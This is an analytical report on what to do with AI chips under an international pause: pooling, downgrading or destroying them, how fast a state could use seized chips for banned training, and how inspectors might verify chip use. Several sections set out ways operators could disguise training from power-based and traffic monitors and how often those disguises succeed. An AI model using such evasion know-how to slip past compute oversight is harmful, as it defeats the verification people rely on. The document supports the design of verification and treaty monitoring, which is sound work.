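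For a batch of B simultaneous users, arithmetic takes about 1.5B milliseconds and memory transfers take about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds. The two overlap, so the total time is the longer of the two. They take equally long at about 870 users, or at about 350 if a downgrade halved the speed of arithmetic. The downgrade would therefore cause no loss of output on a rack with fewer than about 350 users, and would halve the output of one with more than about 870. Epoch AI's comparison with real tests found that memory transfers fall further short of their rated speed than arithmetic does, so the loss in practice would probably be smaller.

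Cutting the links between chips is riskier. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes in the compressed form that Epoch AI assumes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least seven chips working together. Engineers could slow the links between servers at moderate cost, but disabling the links inside an eight-chip server would leave it unable to run large models at a useful speed.

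### What pooling costs

The cost of consolidation depends mainly on how many chips have to move. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. If servers make up about 60 percent of the upfront cost, the same share as in the total cost of ownership, everything else costs about $15 billion per gigawatt. Housing the whole reference stock in new buildings would require 1.6 gigawatts of capacity and cost $24 billion, about as much as the chips are worth. Housing a tenth of it would cost $2.4 billion.

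These figures support leaving chips at large sites and inspecting them there, as Scher and colleagues propose. If governments allowed AI chips only in the 60 or so largest sites, they would have to move nearly three-quarters of the world's computing power.

Moving the chips would be a minor expense. A tenth of the reference stock would fill 12,500 eight-chip servers, and even at $5,000 per server, packing, insuring, moving and reinstalling them would cost about $60 million. Downtime would cost more. Leaving the whole stock idle would forfeit $1.7 billion in rent each month, or $6.8 billion over the 120 days that the draft allows for consolidation. Under Plan A, the wait for monitoring technology could last one or two years, and chips kept in cold storage during that time would miss their most profitable period.

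A thousand inspectors at $300,000 a year each would cost 1.5 percent of the rent. Some of the draft's rules meant to make inspection easier might cost more than the inspectors. Governments would try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, and Scher and colleagues admit that the trouble of separating them could outweigh the benefit to inspectors.

The cost of exposed secrets is the hardest to estimate. Before approving a medium-sized training run, inspectors would examine the code and data, which might include medical records, bank records or trade secrets. The draft would require their access to be logged and forbid them to take storage devices away, but Scher and colleagues still list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan. Customers might leave even without a leak. If a tenth of them moved elsewhere because foreign inspectors were in the building, the owners would lose $2 billion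 a year, several times the inspectors' salaries.

### What each fate keeps

The table gives estimates of what the chips and servers in the reference stock would earn over four years of use. In one case, rents fall by a factor of 1.8 each year, and in the other they stay at the March 2026 level. The figures for supervised inference subtract $5.3 billion for one month of downtime, new buildings for a tenth of the chips, and a thousand inspectors, but do not account for lost customers.

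| Fate | Rents fall 1.8-fold a year | Rents stay level |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | $0 | $0 |
| Sealed storage for four years, then use | Under $1 billion | Up to $49 billion, four years late |
| Permanent downgrade, before monitoring costs | $13–25 billion | $25–49 billion |
| Supervised inference | $20 billion | $44 billion |

Without the pooling costs, supervised chips would earn $25 billion in the falling case. This is close to the hardware's written-down price, as one would expect if buyers in 2026 were allowing for a decline of roughly that speed. The estimate for supervised inference is more robust than the one for storage because it stays above zero in both cases, while storage preserves either almost none or almost all of the chips' value.

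Destroying the chips would leave the buildings, cooling and power connections in place for other uses. Owners might also recover some value by salvaging the scarce high-bandwidth memory, if the agency allowed it.

### The 2026 shortage and the option to resume

Because of the shortage, destroying chips would cost their owner more than the purchase price, since the owner can't simply order replacements. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the causes. In late 2025 the head of TSMC said demand for its most advanced production was about three times what it could supply. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and customers have booked the company's newest production lines through 2028. Meta has decided to run some older data centers for longer than planned.

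CNAS also explains why the shortage might end in a glut. Chip makers overbuilt after the pandemic, when customers double-ordered, and repeated booms and busts have cut the number of major memory makers from more than 20 to three. The rise from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour took five months and added $5.7 billion to the reference stock's yearly rent, slightly more than all the pooling costs in the table. An agreement that took effect during a glut would destroy much less value than one that took effect in 2026.

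Keeping the chips also makes it possible to resume AI work later. Epoch AI notes that a company with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. A tenth of the reference stock could still support several, which might be enough for a good deal of safety research. Governments could therefore destroy most of the stock and keep much of its research value, although the draft's limits would forbid GPT-4-sized runs without an exemption.

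Keeping the chips preserves the option to resume AI development only while the hardware is still worth running. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and chips sold in 2026 would probably not be worth running by the end of it. Under their plan, the ability to resume would depend on chip factories, which at late 2026 rates ship a million H100-equivalents in little more than a week. Existing chips matter much more for a pause of two or three years. Safety researchers could use them from the first day, without waiting behind customers who had already booked new production.

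### Who would lose and who would gain

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. If every owner destroyed half of its capacity, the five American companies would lose about 7 million H100-equivalents and the Chinese companies about 600,000. American owners would bear most of the financial loss, but Chinese companies would have more trouble replacing their chips because American export controls limit what they can buy.

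The companies that train the leading models own few chips, so they would lose access to computing power rather than assets. Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than the reference stock. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a government took the chips Anthropic rents, their owners might be entitled to compensation, and Anthropic might have to stop serving its customers.

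Pooling would shift the losses toward small owners, who would have to move their servers, while large cloud companies might charge rent to house the servers. University researchers could gain if governments reserved some of the pooled capacity for them. CNAS warns that rising prices may shut them out, and Congress gave the National AI Research Resource, which provides academics with computing power, only $30 million for 2026.

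Destroying chips would benefit the owners of those that remained, because rents would rise. If the factories stayed open, chip makers would also gain as former owners bought replacements. Compensation would shift much of the owners' loss to taxpayers, who would pay $21 billion to $26 billion per million H100-equivalents at the written-down price, and more if courts included lost rent.

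## How quickly pooled chips could be turned to banned training: calculations

Chips that answer customers' questions could also train a model that the agreement forbids. Dividing the size of the training run by the speed of the chips gives a rough breakout time:

*training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)*

Utilization is a chip's average speed over a training run as a share of its top speed. Chips fall short of their top speed because they wait for data from memory and from one another. Scher and colleagues use 50 percent, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the reference stock of one million H100-equivalents would perform 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 5 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which the draft's ban on training begins, in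 about 2,000 seconds.

| Size of run | 1 million chips | 100,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP (draft's limit for existing models) | 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 145 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (draft's limit for new models) | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 4 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.3 days | 23 days | 400 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 11.6 days | 116 days | 2,000 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 23 days | 231 days | 4,000 years |

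In these calculations, sixteen chips take four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate half that time because they assume training with 8-bit numbers. Their draft counts operations in whatever format the developer uses, unless converting them to 16-bit operations gives a higher total. An owner who trained with 8-bit numbers would therefore reach each limit in about half the time shown.

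The 33 minutes for the reference stock is not as alarming as it sounds, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. They count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed it by mid-2025. One of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone can download its weights. A government would gain little by seizing a data center to make another model like it, so a breakout matters only if it produces a better model than those already in use.

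### How much computing a frontier model takes

Companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret. In December 2026, however, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, repeated the figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training, the later training that teaches a raw model to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

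On paper, the reference stock could train a typical 2026 Claude model in 2.3 days or less. But Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's two most capable lines, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded 10²⁶. He supposes that one of the Fable models took 3 × 10²⁶, which the reference stock could perform in a week. *Over eight months of progress in two* cites a higher guess from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, around 10²⁷ for Mythos. Nesov expects an even larger Anthropic model in 2027, at about 1.5 × 10²⁷, which would take the reference stock five weeks.

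McCandlish also thinks that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a government that lacked the company's methods would probably need more computing to produce an equally capable model. But he warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some capable models, and Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵ for regulating large developers. The reference stock could pass the lower threshold in under six hours.

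Ordinary training runs take much longer than the times calculated here because companies use far fewer chips. Nesov now guesses that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. At 50 percent utilization, that many chips would take 93 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The reference stock is 40 times as large, but nobody has shown that a developer could use all of it on one model.

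### What would slow a breakout

The formula holds only if ten times as many chips finish the job ten times as fast. Because all the chips work on each training step together, developers use extra chips mainly to process more data per step, but beyond a certain amount, more data hardly improves the step. Suppose a run needs at least 100,000 steps and each takes at least five seconds, however many chips share the work. The run would then take at least 5.8 days, more than twice the 2.3 days in the table.

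The reference stock also wouldn't fit at one site, even one as large as New Carlisle. If slow links connected the sites, each site would have to train separately. Since inference needs only small groups of chips, negotiators could let pooled chips serve customers from clusters of at most 100,000 chips, without fast links between clusters. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in one cluster would take 23 days instead of 2.3. A violator could shorten that only by installing more links first.

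Broken chips cause further delays. If the reference stock wore out evenly over five years, one chip would fail about every two and a half minutes, in addition to any temporary faults. A run that used every chip and stopped for three minutes after each failure would never finish. Operators can keep spare chips and save progress often, but they also need software that can replace a failed chip without stopping the others. Inference operators wouldn't normally have this software, because in inference each small group of chips can fail without affecting the rest.

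Most of the computing that goes into a new model happens outside the final run, as developers test methods, train smaller versions and make attempts that fail. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour per chip, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $130 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, it would have paid for nearly 40 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

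A violator wouldn't need to repeat all of this. Engineers who had already trained a similar model could reuse their methods, and might need only a few rehearsals to adapt them to the seized chips. If rehearsals, restarts and extra post-training used nine times as much computing as a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the total would take 23 days on the reference stock and 231 days on 100,000 chips. This tenfold total is only illustrative. Better evidence may come from companies reporting how they allocate their compute, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes.

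The need for experience also makes some host countries less worrying than others. The United States and China have companies that could start work on the first day. A host without such companies would have to hire an experienced team or learn by trial and error, so its breakout could take many times longer with the same chips.

### What would speed it up

A violator could avoid most of the work by starting from existing weights. In post-training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Anthropic's figures show how much this can add. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, were almost equally good at predicting text, which is what the initial training teaches, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability.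 GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

Reinforcement learning also suits pooled chips better than initial training does, because much of the work is running the model to produce attempts at tasks, which separate groups of chips can do with little communication. Keeping the clusters apart would therefore do less to delay a violator who already had a strong model. The harder part might be assembling the practice tasks and automatic graders, which companies build up over years and a new project can't easily copy.

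Better algorithms would shorten every time in the table. Scher and colleagues note that progress is sometimes faster than the threefold yearly trend. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computation needed about 7.2-fold, or roughly two years of progress at the trend rate.

Algorithmic progress may be much faster for developers catching up to a capability someone else has already shown. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* puts the yearly gain at about 60-fold. A comment on the estimate notes that it changed noticeably when two data points were removed, and that it leaves out proprietary models because nobody outside the companies knows their training compute well enough. The difference between threefold and 60-fold yearly progress matters most for very small stocks. Sixteen H100s can perform about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. At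 threefold progress, it would take about seven years before a year of computing on those chips was enough to match Grok 4, but at 60-fold it would take less than two.

Algorithmic progress could also make a pooled stock more dangerous even as its chips wear out. Suppose a fifth of the reference stock breaks each year, leaving 200,000 chips after four years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, those 200,000 could do the training that would have taken 16 million at the start. Age alone wouldn't make the chips harmless. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 still relied mainly on the H100's generation.

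The United States, the largest host, could seize much more than the reference stock. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that an American national project could accelerate the growth of training compute by two years. After consolidation, some of the organizing for such a project would already be done, since the government would know where every large cluster was and might have staff at the gate.

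### Rebuilding after destruction

If governments destroyed the chips instead, a violator would have to replace them before it could start training. The delay in years would be roughly the number of chips it needs divided by the number it can obtain each year.

If chip sales kept growing at their recent pace, factories would be shipping about 45 million H100-equivalents a year by the end of 2026. At that rate they could replace the reference stock in eight days. Replacing 90 percent of the world's stock would take a year, compared with a year and a half at the average production rate of the previous 12 months.

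A violator wouldn't need to replace all the destroyed chips. The world's factories would produce 100,000 H100-equivalents in less than a day, and that many could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days. No country could claim the whole output, but even a buyer that secured 1 percent of it would collect 100,000 in 81 days. Collecting the chips and running the training would take it about three and a half months, compared with 23 days for a violator that already held 100,000 pooled chips. As long as the factories kept running, destroying the pooled chips would delay this violator by less than three months, plus the time to install the new ones.

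Inspecting chip factories would lengthen the delay. Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow new chips, including their high-bandwidth memory, from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. Factories would have to stop making AI chips that inspectors couldn't track. A violator would have to divert chips while inspectors were watching or take over a factory, and most of the world's advanced chip factories are in Taiwan.

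Removing more of the industry would add years.

| What governments remove | Delay before a violator has chips |
|---|---|
| Nothing; chips stay pooled and running | None |
| The reference stock | 8 days of world output |
| All AI chips | About 13 months of world output |
| All AI chips and the factories | At least 2 to 4 years, the time to build a factory |
| All AI chips and the whole supply chain | A decade or more |

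The estimate of a decade or more is Scher and colleagues' judgement, and they give no calculation for it. It is consistent with the 10 to 20 years that the commenter on *AI 2040* expected, but there is little evidence for either figure, since no country has ever lost its entire chip industry and rebuilt it.

A decade's delay would also achieve much less if research on algorithms continued. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take 1.7 × 10²¹, which 16 H100s could perform in two and a half days. Researchers would probably make slower progress without large clusters to test their ideas on, but nobody knows how much slower. Governments that dismantled the supply chain would therefore still have a reason to restrict research, as Scher and colleagues would do under pooling.

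### Chips that nobody counted

Pooling chips and destroying them both depend on finding them, but the effect of missing some depends on the size of the agreed cut. The country's excess, as a fraction of its permitted stock, is the share of its original stock that was missed divided by the share it was allowed to keep. If the other side fails to count 5 percent of a country's stock, the country is left with 1.5 times the intended amount after a 90 percent cut and six times the intended amount after a 99 percent cut.

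With 50,000 hidden chips, a country that started with the reference stock would have 150,000 chips after the 90 percent cut instead of 100,000. It could then perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 15 days instead of 23. If the agreement required it to destroy all its chips, the hidden ones could still perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 46 days.

Under consolidation, the same error would leave 950,000 chips in monitored facilities and 50,000 hidden. A secret run on the hidden chips would take the same 46 days. In an open breakout, adding them to the pooled chips would give the country only about 5 percent more chips than inspectors expected. Counting errors therefore make little difference under pooling, because the far larger danger is that the country seizes the pooled chips. Destruction removes that danger, and the uncounted chips then account for much of what remains.

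How far ahead a secret run would put its owner also depends on whether the declared chips keep training better models, as they would under Plan A but not under the draft.

### Plan A's hidden 1.5 percent

Plan A estimates that a country hiding 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten. This is compatible with the much shorter times above because it covers the time a secret project would need to automate AI research and pull decisively ahead while everyone else's declared models kept improving. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips. If it had hidden 1.5 percent of them, about 27,000, it could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 weeks.

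In the branch where China cheats, the secret project reaches superintelligence around 2044. In the branch where governments race, companies reach it in 2031, about a year after the pause would have begun. A LessWrong reader asked why a secret project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, and a co-author answered that it would have far fewer chips.

How long a secret project would take depends on how fast its algorithms improve. If a year of racing uses 100 million chips for research, the secret project's 500,000 chips would need 200 years to do the same work with unchanged algorithms. If better algorithms made each chip three times as productive every year, the project would finish in about five years. It would take more than a decade only if its algorithms improved no more than about 1.5-fold a year. This calculation is cruder than the AI Futures Project's model. It leaves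 out chips that would break along the way and the possibility that the researchers could not use faster progress.

Plan A relies on additional chips instead of better algorithms, which supports a low figure, but it would also make companies publish any algorithmic advances they found. Another user replying to backslashN concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had modeled, and that the pause couldn't last as long. Nesov was less sure, because the answer depends on how much computing the truly dangerous capabilities require.

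*Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects and differing intuitions within the team. One author estimated a chance of about 10 percent that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about 50 percent that the agreement itself would collapse or seriously weaken by then. On those estimates, the chips in monitored facilities are a greater worry than undiscovered chips, because a collapse would release all the monitored chips at once.

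### The inputs that matter most

Some of the uncertain inputs barely affect the breakout time, while others could change it from days to years. The table gives a plausible range for each input.

| Input | Range | Effect on breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 30 to 60 percent | 2-fold |
| Chips that can work on one run | 100,000 to 1 million | 10-fold |
| Computing outside the final run | None to nine times the final run | 10-fold |
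| Size of the final run | 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 15-fold |
| One more year of algorithmic progress | 3-fold to 60-fold | 3-fold to 60-fold |

Without further algorithmic progress, the breakout time ranges from just under two days, if every input takes the value most favorable to a violator, to almost 16 years, if every input takes the least favorable. Both extremes are unlikely because experienced engineers wouldn't choose the most wasteful route, and even the best couldn't use a million chips perfectly at the first attempt. If the United States or China controlled the reference stock, a breakout time of a few weeks to a few months seems more plausible for a model like the best of 2026. Starting from existing weights could shorten it.

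Negotiators have the most direct control over the number of chips that can work together. They can't set how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, and they can only slow progress in algorithms. Destroying chips reduces the number permanently only if governments also restrict the factories that could replace them. Under pooling, the number depends on how many chips each site holds and how fast the links between them are. Engineers would have to decide both before the first chips arrived.

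## Whether inspectors can tell what pooled chips are doing: technical tests

Limits on cluster size and link speed slow a breakout only if inspectors can confirm that the limits still hold. Inspectors in a monitored facility would need to check that the chips are still there, that the stored ones are switched off, and that the running ones are doing only permitted work. They could begin the first two checks soon after an agreement took effect, with methods that nuclear inspectors have used for decades. The third depends on techniques that researchers have so far tested only on single chips, in simulations or on paper.

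### Are the chips still there?

According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start this kind of check immediately. They would visit each data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. In practice, they would compare each chip's serial number with the register that the draft agreement requires, then put a numbered seal on the server that would show if anyone had opened it. They would also log visitors at the doors and screen anything large enough to hold a chip.

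After the first full count, inspectors could rely on random samples. If a fraction *p* of the chips is missing, a check of *k* chips picked at random finds at least one gap with this probability:

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

At a site with 100,000 chips, a random check of 300 has a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 1,000. For the same chance of detecting a loss of 16, the most that the draft would leave unmonitored, inspectors would have to check about 17,000. Random checks therefore protect against large thefts, but inspectors have to rely on cameras and doors to stop small ones.

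If chips wear out after five years, as assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 of them would send out about 55 broken ones a day, and inspectors would have to track each one until it was destroyed.

Chips might one day report their own location. A chip would answer coded messages from servers in known places, and the delay would show the maximum distance between them. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds puts the chip no more than 200 kilometers from the server. Owners could avoid admitting inspectors and would reveal only a rough location. But each chip would need a secret key to sign its replies, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone could trust the answers. The method would add little in a pooled facility, where a camera already covers the hall, but would be more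 useful for the small groups of chips that the draft leaves with their owners.

### Are the stored chips switched off?

An unplugged chip draws no power, while an H100 at full load draws up to 700 watts and some newer chips draw more. Inspectors could put a meter on the supply line of a storage hall that should use only enough electricity for lights and cameras. Sixteen H100s running at full load there would add about 11 kilowatts, which would stand out. In a working data center with 100,000 chips, the same 16 would account for about 0.01 percent of the power, too little to detect with a meter on the whole building. Stored chips therefore need a separate hall and supply line. Inspectors could also keep the power cables.

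If inspectors find a sealed chip drawing power, the rules have been broken, whatever the chip was computing. Inspectors don't need to know anything about the owner's software or customers, so sealed storage exposes few secrets. The main burden is keeping the seals, cameras and staff reliable for years.

### Reading the power supply of running chips

Training and inference use the same arithmetic, but in different patterns. Only training updates the weights. Each update mostly involves moving data to and from memory, so the chip's power use dips briefly.

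In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether an outsider could detect such patterns. They clamped a coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer version of the H100. The coil senses changes in current without using the chip's software. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 open AI models and 25 other kinds of computing, and fitted a statistical classifier to sort them into training, inference and non-AI work. The classifier was right 97 percent of the time on models that were not in its training data.

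They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. When they tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it to the other three, it caught at least 99 percent of the training in three cases, but only 48 to 88 percent in the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip during updates raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

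Gargiulo and Kulp cite a study that used chips' built-in sensors to identify training with about 98 percent accuracy, which fell to 43 percent against the hardest disguise. The bigger problem is that the operator controls the software that reports the sensors' readings, whereas inspectors would own and guard an external probe.

A classifier may miss a disguise that its designers never thought of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead fits a monitor to recordings of permitted work so that it raises an alarm at anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from a single H200 and hid short bursts of training among the declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 scored bursts, the shortest about five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

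That rate would be too high for a whole facility. If each of 100,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. The true rate is uncertain, because the estimate rests on one alarm. Inspectors could give priority to alarms from many chips at once, since a large training run needs thousands of chips. Kimpson's test can't show how well that would work, because it used one chip and a model with only 168 million weights.

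The method also depends on a trustworthy baseline, the recording of permitted work that the monitor uses for comparison. When Kimpson left idle time out of the baseline, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of later idle time. Inspectors would notice that failure quickly, but a corrupted baseline is worse because it can leave the monitor silent while a chip is training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several sessions and regularly run known training to check that the monitor responds. In one check, a monitor using a baseline from a single session wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

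An alarm shows only that the chip did something its operator hadn't declared. Even ordinary non-AI computing set off the monitor almost continuously. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't by itself prove a violation. An agreement would need rules for how quickly the operator must explain an alarm and what inspectors may examine in the meantime.

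### One meter for the whole building

A meter on the building's electricity supply would be simpler to install than a probe on every chip. During training, thousands of chips compute and then slow down together to exchange results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves to follow this rhythm as it drifts. In five-minute observations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

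They also tried eight disguises, and one was often effective. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model with the disguise. At that rate, a run that would take 100,000 chips 23 days would take 44 to 84 days, which gives inspectors more time to detect it. But a disguise that worked on the first day might keep working, so the chance of escaping detection doesn't necessarily shrink with each extra day.

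Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the power data in this study because they had no measurements from a real facility. Their method detects a rhythm, not training itself, so other computing with a similar rhythm would also set it off.

Governments might also want to use electricity to limit the total amount of hidden work, because every calculation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that this works poorly. They measured Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much undeclared computing the power readings could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116 percent of what the machine could do in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips work faster with shorter numbers. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, they could cut the figure to 5.9 percent at best.

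At 5.9 percent of its full speed, the reference stock could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 days. Power readings couldn't rule out secret computing at up to that speed, though a real cheater might manage much less. So inspectors couldn't use a power meter alone to certify that a large facility had stayed below the draft's limits.

### Recording the traffic and re-running the work

Another approach is to make the operator account for all data that enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on all the data cables to the outside world to compute hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal its contents. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, inspectors would choose hashes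 at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure room, where computers would repeat the calculation and check that it gave the recorded result.

Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, would give each side its own copy of what the other's equipment sends. The operator could confirm that inspectors received only hashes, and inspectors could confirm that nobody had changed the hashes.

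Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of revealing misreporting in 0.1 percent of records, however much traffic there was. For the reference stock, 0.1 percent of a year's computing would be about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 16 times the draft's limit for a new model. To have a 95 percent chance of catching misreporting as small as that limit, inspectors would need about 47,000 checks a year, or 130 a day, if every record stood for the same amount of computing. Automated equipment could probably manage that.

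Making sure that the records covered all the work would be harder. Devices at the edge of the network can't observe calculations whose results stay inside, so Cankaya and colleagues would add physical monitoring and other checks on how the chips are used. They haven't yet tested the design in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion. Other engineers, however, have built devices that do parts of the job at the higher speed.

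When inspectors re-run the work, the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, because chips round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the last digits. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed two ways to estimate how much variation is legitimate and tested them on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. Cankaya and colleagues note that inference can already be repeated exactly on identical hardware with identical settings, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for doing this with a large commercial model. A facility with uniform chips could require such software.

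*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that inspectors repeat calculations on several computers of different designs, in case one is compromised, and cut the monitored chips off from outside networks. Wiping the chips' memory would add protection. Repeating calculations works better for checking inference than training, because a small group of chips can reproduce an answer, but repeating a step of a large training run could take as many chips as the original.

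### Restricting what the chips can do

Inspectors would have less to detect if the chips were physically unsuited to large training runs. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the links between chips especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a connection to the outside that is fast enough only for sending and receiving text, not for efficient training across many groups. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the operator's code.

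A limit of 128 chips per group would prevent a frontier training run within a single group, but not every run that the draft bans. At 50 percent utilization, 128 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP, the draft's limit for further training of existing models, in about 18 days, and the limit for new models in about six months. Governments that adopted the draft's limits would still need other ways to detect small training runs, but they would have weeks or months to detect them.

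Controls attached to the chips could be more precise. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a secure processor next to each AI chip that could save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or block connections to other chips. A tamper-proof enclosure might destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Owners might not want an enclosure that could destroy an expensive chip by mistake, and the makers would have to show that false triggers were rare.

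### What exists and when the rest might be ready

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses whether governments could check various kinds of AI agreement. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which companies could train models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, algorithms might improve quickly, and militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that an agreement might have to cover.

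They concluded that governments can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They also found that governments can already verify an agreement to pool resources, but this finding has limited relevance to surrendered chips. By pooling, they mean that states contribute resources to a shared project, as in the European Coal and Steel Community, and the project's own institutions show members how it uses those resources. If chips stayed in private hands and served private customers under supervision, governments would have to verify what the data centers compute.

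Forecasts for the separate methods range from no delay to several years.

| Method | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and cameras | Available now | Scher and Thiergart |
| Demonstration of traffic recording | A few months for a small team | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Monitoring technology for Plan A | 1 to 2 years | Astral Codex Ten |
| One type of secure processor for existing chips | Under 2 years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
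| On-chip controls that withstand a capable state | 2 to 5 years | Aarne, Fist and Withers |
| Retrofitting existing chips with such controls | 1 to 2 more years | Scher and colleagues |
| Rules on data center computing | Verifiable after 5 years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

The forecasts disagree less than they seem to because they cover different situations. Plan A's forecast of one or two years is for declared sites that foreign auditors can visit, while Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated when chips could withstand covert attacks by a state. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often replace technology, and inspectors would have the most access at a pooled facility.

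These periods all start when somebody funds the work. Cankaya's *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on a first product, which would combine add-on monitoring devices with a secure room for re-running declared work. It says the field is short of people and money, and that almost nobody in mainland China works on verifying AI treaties. Chinese engineers would need time to examine any American-designed system before their government could rely on it, and the forecasts may not include that time.

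Some equipment exists. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, TIME, August 2026) reports on a small group of engineers working on such technology. Amodo Design, which rents out chips fitted with measuring instruments, hosted the H200s in the tests by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson.

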